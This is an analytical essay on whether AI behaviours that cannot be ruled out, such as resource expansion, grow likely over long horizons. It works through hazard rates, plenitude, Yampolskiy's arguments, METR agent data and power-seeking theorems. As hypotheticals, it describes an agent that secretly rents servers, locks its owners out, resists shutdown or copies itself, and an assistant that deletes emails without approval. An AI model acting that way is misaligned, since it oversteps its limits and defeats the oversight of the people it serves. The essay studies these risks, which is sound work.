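# Possible but Unlikely Behaviours of Artificial Agents over Long Time Horizons

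## What does it mean to say that a behaviour cannot be ruled out?

An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions over time. Much of the worry about advanced agents concerns things that nobody has yet seen a given agent do, such as disabling its own off switch, copying itself onto other machines, or gathering money and computing power without limit. A common argument, the argument from non-exclusion, is that because nobody can rule such behaviour out, it will probably happen given enough time. This inference holds in some circumstances and fails in others, and knowing that a behaviour cannot be ruled out is not enough to tell which circumstances apply.

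Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of the servers behind its website and plans to leave it running for five years. Once an hour the agent decides what to do, such as restarting a machine, moving traffic or renting another server out of a monthly budget. At any of these decisions, it might start acquiring resources that nobody authorised, for example by opening a second account with a cloud provider and renting machines without the company's knowledge. If it continued to acquire money, computing power, energy, matter or influence beyond what its owners gave it, that would be resource expansion. Although nobody has seen the server agent do this, it is impossible to show that it never will.

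### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that the server agent "could" start expanding may mean that the behaviour is logically possible, in the sense that a description of the agent renting secret machines contains no contradiction. Almost any behaviour passes this test, including renting every server on Earth. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason why such claims are so easily true. The space of possible minds is very large, so there are many chances for at least one mind to behave in a given way, and for a claim about all minds to have an exception.

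Physical possibility is a stricter test. The behaviour must be consistent with the laws of nature and, for practical purposes, with the agent's equipment. An agent cannot rent secret servers if it can pay only with a card that the bank blocks at the budget limit and has no other way to get machines, even if the scenario sounds coherent.

A behaviour cannot be ruled out if nothing known about the agent excludes it, whatever its probability. Whether we can rule it out therefore depends on what we know as well as on the agent. An engineer who has never looked at the bank's settings cannot rule out secret renting, even if the card block makes it impossible, but a colleague who has looked can. Something we cannot rule out may even be logically impossible. A person who has not calculated some distant digit of pi cannot rule out that it is a 7, though if it is not a 7, it never could have been.

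The fourth claim is that the behaviour's probability is above some positive number, such as one in a thousand over the five years. It is the only one of the four that includes a number, and calculating what will happen over time requires one.

The fact that our evidence does not exclude a behaviour does not guarantee it any fixed minimum probability above zero. Suppose that ten thousand firms rent out servers, and that nothing rules out any of them as the firm the agent would approach first if it went astray. At most one of these ten thousand behaviours can happen, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. But if every behaviour that we could not rule out had a probability of at least one in a thousand, the total would be at least ten. Any lower minimum fails in the same way if the possibilities are divided finely enough, for example by firm and by hour.

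On a weaker reading, "cannot be ruled out" means only that a behaviour has a probability above zero, which tells us very little. If the probability were one in a million trillion trillion at each hourly decision, the total over five years would still be negligible. On this reading, a careful reasoner gives every unexcluded behaviour some probability above zero, because ordinary updating on evidence can never raise a probability of exactly zero. This seems a sensible rule for a finite list of outcomes, but it is awkward for endless sequences. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, yet standard probability theory gives that outcome a probability of zero.

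If a behaviour has some positive chance of occurring at every decision, that chance can still shrink towards zero over the years. A stronger claim is that the chance never falls below some fixed positive minimum. People who argue from the fact that a behaviour cannot be ruled out usually have grounds for the weaker claim but need something closer to the stronger one.

Failing to rule out a behaviour still matters, even though it is not a forecast that the behaviour will occur. If the company promises its customers that the agent will *never* rent machines without permission, it is not entitled to that promise while even one way of doing so has not been ruled out. Where the possible harm is very large, this alone may be a good reason to investigate further.

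### Horizon, hazard and states with no exit

The phrase "given enough time" leaves several quantities unspecified. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of decisions, over which the behaviour could occur. The server agent makes one decision an hour for five years, so its horizon is 43,800 decisions.

The hazard is the chance, for example one in 100,000, that the event happens in the next period or at the next decision, given that it has not happened yet. This condition matters because the hazard at decision 30,000 applies only to an agent that has made 29,999 decisions without the event, and that record may be evidence about what sort of agent it is.

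The cumulative probability is the chance that the event happens at least once within the horizon. If the hazard stays at the assumed one in 100,000 per hour, the cumulative probability over five years is about 35 per cent. But saying that the behaviour cannot be ruled out is equally consistent with a hazard of one in ten billion per hour, which gives a cumulative probability of about four in a million. These results differ by a factor of roughly 80,000, even though the horizon and the state of ignorance are the same.

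An absorbing state is a condition that an agent, or a whole society, cannot leave once it has entered it. If the company has an even chance each month of discovering the secret machines and shutting them down, the state is not absorbing, and the chance that the machines are still running after ten months is below one in a thousand. If instead the agent has permanently locked the company out of every account and backup, the chance of recovery is zero in every later month. A permanent loss of human control would be an absorbing state on the largest scale. Arguments about AI emphasise whether something happens "at least once" because entering an absorbing state once is enough to make it permanent. Over five years, one of the server agent's payments will almost certainly fail at least once, but this doesn't matter because the agent pays again.

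### Two writers who claimed more than possibility

The best-known arguments for expecting resource expansion rest on instrumental goals, not on the claim that it cannot be ruled out. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, as people save money to buy a house, while a final goal is pursued for its own sake.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) listed "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a 2008 conference talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009) was a robot that only plays chess. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

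An intelligent system, as Omohundro uses the term, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because they help with almost any goal. Its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who loses those resources. The same reasoning applies to the server agent. More machines mean fewer outages, so if its only goal is to keep the website up, the budget is an obstacle.

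Omohundro claimed that "almost every" sufficiently powerful system would show such tendencies unless designers did enough to counteract them. This is much stronger than saying that some system might behave this way, but it is a conditional forecast, and how reassuring the condition is depends on how hard the tendencies are to counteract. Omohundro thought it close to hopeless to counteract the drive to self-improve, because a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If it were given a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build a proxy to run the altered code instead. However, he was reasoning about idealised goal-seekers and offered no observations of real ones.

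In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He notes in a footnote that this is a claim about logical possibility and does not mean that a given combination would be easy to build in practice. The thesis alone is therefore no basis for estimating how likely any combination is.

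In his other thesis, instrumental convergence, Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood. He starts from the premise that, across many different final goals and situations, attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal. He concludes that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". They include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. Critics have challenged the step from the premise that these values would help agents to the conclusion that many agents are likely to pursue them.

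Bostrom writes "many" agents in the thesis but "almost any" in the sentence leading up to it. Many agents could still be a small share of the enormous range of possible ones, so only "almost any" supports a high probability for an agent we know nothing else about.

Bostrom's boldest conclusion, unlimited acquisition, is also restricted to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology good enough to make further resources very easy to obtain. Even a modest goal may not limit what such an agent acquires. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to check the count, so long as checking had no downside and no other action would serve its goal better. Bostrom grants that agents without such technology may often find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and that rivals complicate matters in ways not yet understood. The server agent is much closer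 to these exceptions, since it pays the market rate for every machine and its owners may be monitoring its spending.

Bostrom also had doubts about the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Likewise, the server agent could end up renting too many machines without having a drive to acquire them.

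Arbital states the logical form of such claims more plainly than either author does. To call a strategy convergent is to make a claim about the default, or about most cases. The entry sketches a test: take a large set of goals that short computer programs can express, and ask whether strategies of the kind in question would best serve at least 90 per cent of them. Even a clear yes would not predict what any real laboratory will build, because engineers may try to build one of the exceptions and may succeed. Deriving a probability about the server agent from a share of possible goals requires a further premise about how that agent came to have its goal.

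### The principle of plenitude

Philosophers had argued for more than two thousand years over whether everything possible must become actual before anyone applied the question to machines. Lovejoy (1936), in *The Great Chain of Being*, gave the idea its usual name, the principle of plenitude, which is the assumption that "no genuine potentiality of being can remain unfulfilled". He traced it from Plato's *Timaeus*, in which a divine craftsman, being good and therefore free of envy, leaves no possible kind of creature out of the world, through medieval theology to the late eighteenth century. This version is mostly about the variety of things that exist. Jaakko Hintikka, in *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, states a version about time. In its crude form, it says that "in the long run everything possible happens".

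The classic denial of plenitude comes from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. He observes that something able to move other things might not do so, and then there would be no movement, "for that which has a potency need not exercise it". Lovejoy took this and a similar remark elsewhere in the work as a formal rejection of the principle.

Aristotle may not have held to his denial that every possibility is eventually realised. Hintikka thinks that Lovejoy got Plato's and Aristotle's views nearly the wrong way round. In a separate paper, *Aristotelian Infinity* (Hintikka, 1966), he argues that Aristotle accepted a qualified version of the principle, on which no genuine possibility stays unrealised for an infinite time. In *How to Save Aristotle from Modal Collapse*, von Barandy (2013) explains the problem with this reading, which is that it makes whatever is always true necessarily true. Scholars still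 disagree about the reading.

The guarded version is the interesting one for the argument from non-exclusion because of an example that Hintikka has to accommodate. Aristotle mentions a coat that someone could cut up but that wears out first. This possibility is never realised, but it does not violate the guarded principle, because the coat does not last forever. The same reasoning applies to the server agent. The company will retire it after five years, so a principle about infinite time has no bearing on what it does before then.

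Plenitude can also be true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999) describes an ancient usage in which "possible" means "actual at least some of the time". Everything possible then happens, but nobody can call a behaviour possible without knowing that it occurs at some point, and failing to rule it out does not show that it does. Hintikka makes the related point that the principle only equates possibilities with their realisations, so a thinker can satisfy it by recognising very few possibilities. Kant endorsed plenitude as a young man but later warned against inferring the real possibility of a thing from the logical possibility of its concept, a substitution that would satisfy "only the simple-minded".

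### From possible to likely

A behaviour is not likely merely because it cannot be ruled out. Three other things could plausibly make it likely, and the first is accumulation over time. A small hazard, repeated often enough, can add up to near-certainty if it does not fade too quickly. Hazards that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum are called summable. For example, if the hazard is one per cent in the first year and halves each year, the cumulative probability never exceeds two per cent, however long the agent runs.

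Omohundro and Bostrom argue from the convergence of goals. If extra resources would help an agent achieve most of the goals it might plausibly have, and if capable agents seek resources for that reason, then expansion is likely from the start.

The remaining candidate is selection among many agents. If one of ten thousand equally sized server agents doubles its holdings every year while the rest stay the same, after fourteen years it will hold more than all the others combined. Expansion would then dominate the population even though the other 9,999 agents never attempted it, and the chance that any particular company's agent goes astray could remain very small.

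## When does a small chance become near-certainty?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no advanced AI system can stay safe indefinitely. In 2024 an interviewer asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he replied that controlling such a system would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The essay *Designing for perpetual control* opens with another of his remarks from that year, in which he called it a "perpetual safety device". Such a device would have to guarantee that every new version of a system that keeps learning and rewriting its own code is as safe as the last.

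Ordinary software often fails, and people recover. If someone hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card. With an existential risk, Yampolskiy argues, "you only get one chance". Safety would therefore require writing the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more while it modifies itself and hostile people interfere with it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his argument into premises, including that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely, and that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it.

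*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that the best we can hope for is safer AI, and that anything less than complete safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, the interviewer suggested that very high confidence might be enough even if certainty is impossible. Yampolskiy replied that if a system makes a billion decisions a minute, and they are nearly but not completely safe, "you're guaranteed to have a failure mode your first day".

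Yampolskiy has often put the chance of extinction from AI above 99 per cent, but he did not calculate that figure from a failure rate. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he meant a controlled superintelligence is as impossible to build as a perpetual motion machine. He added that once an uncontrolled superintelligence exists, "it's a question of time" before it acts against us. Whether enough time makes such an act nearly certain is partly a mathematical question.

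### A hazard that never changes

Let p be the hazard in each year, and suppose that it stays the same forever. The chance of getting through the first year without the event is 1 − p. The chance of getting through the second year, given a safe first year, is again 1 − p, so the chance of two safe years is (1 − p)². The chance of n safe years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the cumulative probability over n years is

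1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the yearly hazard p is constant and above zero, the chance that the event happens within n years approaches one as n grows. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the event is more likely than not after 693 years and 99 per cent likely after about 4,600. With a hazard of one in a billion a year, it takes about 693 million years to become more likely than not. (For small hazards, the chance reaches 50 per cent after about 0.693/p years, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of two.) It is true in both cases that the event will happen "given enough time", but only the first risk might trouble a civilisation that hopes to last.

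Yampolskiy's example of a billion decisions a minute amounts to 1.44 trillion a day. At that rate, a failure on the first day would be more likely than not unless the chance of failure per decision were below about one in two trillion. He is therefore right that a safety record that sounds excellent, such as 99.9 per cent of decisions made safely, would be hopeless at that speed.

The calculation needs two further assumptions. Each failure must be a catastrophe, since the premise about having only one chance doesn't apply to a wrong decision that somebody can correct. The hazard must also persist from one decision to the next, which a large number of decisions doesn't guarantee. A pocket calculator that adds correctly will go on adding correctly a trillion times, because every sum uses the same circuit. Similarly, a billion decisions by one program are not a billion separate gambles, because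 if the program lacks a certain flaw, none of its decisions will show it.

"Zero bugs" for a hundred years is a stricter standard than is needed to keep the chance of catastrophe over a century below one per cent. A constant hazard of one in 10,000 a year would be enough. That is still very demanding, and nobody knows how to demonstrate that a superintelligent system meets it.

### Hazards that shrink

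No real hazard stays constant forever. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result that allows the hazard to change. They study AI assistants that break a safety instruction the user gave much earlier. For example, a user asks an assistant to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Many messages later, the user asks it to resume the job, and it deletes emails without asking.

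The occasions on which the agent could break the rule are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The hazard on occasion k is the probability that the agent breaks the rule on that occasion, given everything that has happened before it. Suppose this hazard is at least some number εₖ after any history in which the agent has not yet broken the rule. If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is infinite, the agent will eventually break the rule with probability one.

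The proof starts with the chance of no violation in the first n occasions, which is at most (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ). Since 1 − x is never larger than e⁻ˣ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ). If the sum grows without limit, the chance of no violation falls to zero. When every εₖ equals ε, the chance of at least one violation in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is again the formula for a constant hazard.

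The result does not require the agent's decisions to be independent of each other. Each hazard is already conditional on the whole history, and multiplying such conditional chances is valid however the decisions are connected. The objection sometimes made to accumulation arguments, that an agent's successive decisions are closely connected, therefore fails here. The demanding requirement is that the minimum hazard must hold after *every* safe history, including one in which the agent has behaved perfectly for decades and its owners have repaired every weakness they found.

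Shen and colleagues stress that a positive hazard on every occasion does not guarantee an eventual violation. In their counterexample, the hazard is one half on the first occasion and halves on each occasion after that. A violation is always possible, yet the chance that none ever happens is about 29 per cent. They present their result as a sufficient condition and say it does not show that every agent with some randomness in its behaviour must eventually violate safety.

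A closer contrast shows how fine the dividing line is. Suppose that the hazard in period k is 1/(k + 1), so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and onwards. The chance of surviving n periods, meaning that the event has not yet happened, is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This falls to zero, so the event is certain to happen eventually.

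Now suppose that the hazard in period k is 1/(k + 1)², which gives 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of avoiding the behaviour in period k is 1 − 1/(k + 1)², which equals k/(k + 1) multiplied by (k + 2)/(k + 1). Over n periods, the first fractions multiply to 1/(n + 1), as before, and the second multiply to (n + 2)/2. The chance of survival is therefore (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which falls towards one half as n grows. These hazards are summable, and half of all agents with such hazards would never show the behaviour, however long they ran.

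The table compares both cases with a constant hazard of one per cent. It gives the chance that the event has still not happened.

| Periods passed | Constant hazard of 1% | Hazard of 1/(k + 1) | Hazard of 1/(k + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 91% | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 37% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |

In all three columns, the behaviour remains possible in every period. In the last two, the hazard also falls towards zero, and whether the behaviour is certain to occur eventually depends only on how fast it falls. No finite record of an agent's behaviour can establish which kind of hazard it has, because a hazard that has followed one pattern so far can follow the other from now on.

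The premise that verification can approach certainty but never reach it does not establish that a system will eventually fail. Suppose that engineers verify each new version more thoroughly than the last, and that the chance of a version failing, if no earlier version has failed, is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. No version is certain to be safe, yet there is an even chance that none ever fails. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the premise still holds, but failure is certain.

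Yampolskiy has a reason to expect the hazards not to decline. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that defenders could keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence would become too large and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. If he is right, the hazard grows with each generation of AI, and a small chance could quickly become a near-certainty. This would be a much better argument than pointing to the lack of a safety guarantee, but it is a forecast about the balance between attack and defence, which someone could dispute while agreeing that perfect safety is impossible.

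The comparison with perpetual motion fails because conservation of energy applies to every machine that anyone could build, whereas no known law of the same kind sets a lowest possible hazard for software. *Designing for perpetual control* supposes instead that only a tiny fraction of the ways a learning machine could modify itself are safe, and asks whether it would not end up on an unsafe path "given enough time". But that fraction is a probability only if the machine is about equally likely to take any of the possible paths. Almost no possible strings of characters are working programs, but programmers still write working programs because they don't type at random. The essay also asserts that complex evolutionary dynamics would defeat any built-in correction, which would matter a great deal if true but needs its own argument.

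A reader of the essay commented that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine, so the same logic applies to it. The argument therefore gives no special reason to fear AI until someone shows that AI adds to the hazard. The comment doesn't refute the argument, since people may well destroy themselves eventually with or without AI.

Even when the sum of the hazards is infinite, so that the event happens eventually with probability one, it may be very unlikely within any practical period. If the hazard in year k is 0.0001/k, the number of years before the event becomes more likely than not has about 3,000 digits. Summable hazards can still be very dangerous. In the example with hazards of a half, a quarter and an eighth, the chance of a violation by the third occasion is 67 per cent. For an agent that will run for five years or a civilisation planning for five hundred, the hazard accumulated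 over that period matters more than whether the sum over infinite time is finite.

### Not knowing the hazard

The calculations so far treat the hazard as known, but nobody knows the hazard of resource expansion for any real agent. Averaging over its possible values and putting the average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an agent's hazard is zero, perhaps because its design makes the behaviour impossible, and a 10 per cent chance that its hazard is one per cent a year. The cumulative probability of the behaviour can never exceed 10 per cent, because the behaviour can occur only if the hazard is above zero. This probability reaches 9.99 per cent after 693 years and barely rises after that. The average hazard in the first year is 0.1 per cent, and if it stayed at that level, the behaviour would be more likely than not to occur within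 693 years.

The average hazard falls over time, even though the agent does not change, because each year without the event is evidence that the agent is not the dangerous kind. After a century without the event, the probability that it is the dangerous kind has dropped from 10 per cent to about 3.9 per cent, so the hazard for the next year has dropped to about 0.04 per cent.

Someone might object that nobody should be 90 per cent confident that a hazard is exactly zero. If the harmless kind of agent instead has a hazard of one in a billion a year, the event is certain in the very long run, but its cumulative probability is only 10.001 per cent after 10,000 years and stays close to 10 per cent for millions of years. Over any horizon that people plan for, the probability therefore depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent chance that the agent is not the harmless kind.

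That figure might be far too low, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control forever would be appalling. The reassurance from safe years also depends on the agent staying the same. If a company replaces its agent with a new model every year, the old model's record may be weak evidence about the new one. Suppose that each new model has an independent 10 per cent chance of being the dangerous kind, and that each dangerous model runs long enough to do harm. The cumulative probability of harm then passes one half with the seventh model. The accumulation argument is strongest in this form, which fits Yampolskiy's picture of systems that keep changing better than a single agent repeating a single gamble does.

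### States with no exit

The formula gives the chance that an event happens at least once, which is the wrong measure for many events. Suppose that the server agent has a one per cent chance each month of starting to rent secret machines, and that the company again has an even chance each month of shutting them down. Over forty years, the agent is almost certain to rent secret machines at least once. But because the company keeps shutting them down, they are running only about two per cent of the time, and that share does not grow.

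If the company could never recover, the same one per cent chance each month would give it a 99 per cent probability of being permanently locked out within forty years. Yampolskiy's point that we get only one chance implies that losing control of a superintelligence would be an absorbing state of this kind. Having only one chance could also make the hazard itself harder to reduce. Engineers usually make things safer by studying what went wrong, and nobody could learn from a first failure that had no survivors, although they might learn from smaller failures before it.

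A good state can be absorbing too. Shen and colleagues note that if an agent enters a region of behaviour that someone has verified it can never leave, and in which no violation is possible, all its later hazards are zero. Suppose each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe and a 0.9 per cent chance of reaching permanent safety. One of the two will eventually happen, and the chance that it is catastrophe is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent, even though the yearly hazard until then is the same one that produced near-certainty earlier. Retiring an agent after five years also ends its risk, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

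### Hazard per month and hazard per advance

The risk of a catastrophe can depend on how much capability developers add as well as on how much time passes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast AI companies should develop stronger systems, defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and, following Bostrom (2014), separates two sources of risk. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates month by month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

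Gan treats time as continuous, so hazards add up. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. If H is the cumulative hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, which here is about 11 per cent. Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 99 per cent and subtracting the result from 1 gives almost the same answer.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, has suggested capping the existential risk that each frontier company may create at, for example, one per cent a month. A company that stayed at that cap would create an 11 per cent risk in one year and a 45 per cent risk in five. Five companies at the cap would together create a 45 per cent risk in a single year if their hazards added up. A cap on the monthly hazard therefore limits the eventual risk only if something also limits the number of months.

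Step hazard comes from making a transition, so it need not grow with time. As an invented example, let the step hazard of moving from today's AI to some much stronger system be 0.5 in total, and let the state hazard be 0.01 a month throughout. If development takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.68 and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If it takes ten years, the step hazard is still 0.5, but the state hazard grows to 1.2 and the probability rises to 82 per cent. Slower development is more dangerous in this example because I have left out any benefit from the extra time. In Gan's model, safety research can use that time to lower both hazards.

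If step hazard were the only danger, a world that stopped at that stronger system would face a risk of 39 per cent, however many centuries followed. The risk approaches certainty only if capability keeps advancing forever and the hazard of each advance doesn't shrink fast enough. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes a friend with such an endless sequence in mind, who objects that people talk of aligning AI once, although they would have to align "AGI, and AGI+, and AGI++" and every system after that. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can.) It is unknown whether there are endlessly many such steps, each with its own new danger.

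### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers have measured one kind of hazard, the chance of failing at a task, thousands of times in real agents. The research organisation METR gave AI agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long each task takes a person. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explains this pattern well.

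In this model, every agent has a half-life, which is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. If that is one day's work, the agent has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of these means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The model also predicts that the longest task an agent completes 80 per cent of the time is about 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

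A constant hazard fitted human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6 per cent at twelve hours. The actual rate was above 20 per cent.

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying lifetimes that has an extra number for the shape of the hazard. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard. The hazard rises if the shape is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if the shape is below 1, so that whatever has survived so far becomes less likely to fail. The shape was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis, which had lasted less than a year.

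With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, doubling the length of a task on which an agent succeeds half the time cuts its success rate to about 35 per cent, instead of the 25 per cent expected under a constant hazard. The hazard keeps falling as the task goes on, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so the agent is still nearly certain to fail a long enough task. The data are also not enough to establish how agents behave at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, yet their estimates of the task length at which an agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

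Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that we cannot conclude from such curves that the hazard falls within a task. If each task has its own constant hazard, higher for harder tasks, the combined curve looks exactly like one with a falling hazard. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The same effect occurred in the example of the two kinds of agent, where the average hazard fell although neither kind changed.

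Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts will succeed half the time. When Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs, he found no evidence that hazards fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the leading models. In the newer of two data releases, the evidence of a rise disappeared when he kept only the tasks on which people had been timed.

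Zhao's reading also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. He tested this by giving the model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48. The assumption also failed on a second model. So even with tens of thousands of recorded runs, researchers do not know whether the hazard of task failure rises, falls or stays level as an agent works. There are no recorded cases of irreversible loss of control from which to estimate how that hazard changes over time.

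Task failure also differs from dangerous behaviour. An agent that gets stuck halfway through a task has failed without harming anyone, while an agent that kept a website running by secretly renting servers could count as a success. Shen and colleagues, who also measured rule-breaking in present agents, score safety separately from completion for this reason, and the violation they study occurs only when the agent finishes the job. The two hazards could move in opposite directions as agents improve, because an agent that rarely fails would also be better at acquiring resources if it tried. We therefore can't calculate the chance that an agent will start to expand from the fact that its half-life on software tasks is one hour.

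## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that most goals give a capable agent reasons to survive and acquire resources, and other researchers have since tried to support that claim mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presented the first formal theory of what perfect decision-makers tend to do across many possible goals, and most later theorems build on it. These theorems prove that certain actions are best for most of those goals, but not how likely any real agent is to take them.

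### Decisions, rewards and patience

The theory uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified models of an agent making one decision after another. Each has a list of states, a list of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of moving to each state after each action. For the server agent, "three machines running, website up" could be a state, and renting another machine could be an action. The chances depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

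A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as its reward each time it is in that state. To value a reward t steps away, the agent multiplies it by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about half a per cent of its value, and if γ is 0.999, it keeps 95 per cent. An agent with a discount rate close to 1 is therefore very patient, although the name might suggest the opposite.

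A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward on average. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents. Shutdown is usually an absorbing state, meaning a state that leads only back to itself.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average reward an agent could obtain from it across a range of reward functions. In symbols, the power of state s is

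(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s itself. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no influence over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches one.

Suppose we draw each state's reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is off can only stay off, so the power of the off state is the average of one draw, or 1/2. If an agent can choose between two states and remain in the better one, its power is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9.

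These numbers depend on which reward functions go into the average. If we consider only a reward function that rewards only being off, the off state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which reassign the same numbers among the states. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or escape and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a fruit is the best outcome in the other four.

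Suppose a large room contains a copy of a small room, so that the agent can do the equivalent of anything it could do in the small room once we relabel some of the states. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power. Here, this means that for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations give the large room more power as give the small room more.

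The theorems also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the agent can enter each room only through that room's own door, then at least as many permutations favour the door to the large room as favour the other door. Both results hold at every discount rate, but "at least as many" could mean a bare majority or even a tie.

Exact copies of this kind are rare, and Turner and colleagues describe the condition as hard to satisfy. Their result for an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time requires less, because it depends only on where the agent could settle permanently. They prove that such agents tend not to end up in any particular final state. A robot that tends not to settle in the middle of a room may still pass through it. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so agents that tend not to end up there also tend never to enter it.

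The action most likely to be optimal does not always lead to the most power. In a small environment in the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour, just as a central railway station gives access to more places than a local stop but is out of the way for most local journeys.

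### One way to be off and N ways to stay on

Suppose the company asks the server agent to shut down. If the agent complies, it will be off for good. If it stays on, it can settle in any of N other final states, such as running the website on three machines or on four. The agent's reward depends only on its final state, and we draw the reward of each final state independently from the same continuous distribution.

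There are N + 1 rewards. Ties have probability zero because the distribution is continuous, and each state is equally likely to have the largest reward because all the draws are alike. The off state is therefore best with probability 1/(N + 1), and staying on is optimal with probability

1 − 1/(N + 1) = N/(N + 1).

The share is 50 per cent with one way of staying on, 90 per cent with nine, and 99.9 per cent with 999. Arbital's test for a convergent strategy requires 90 per cent. The shape of the distribution does not affect these figures.

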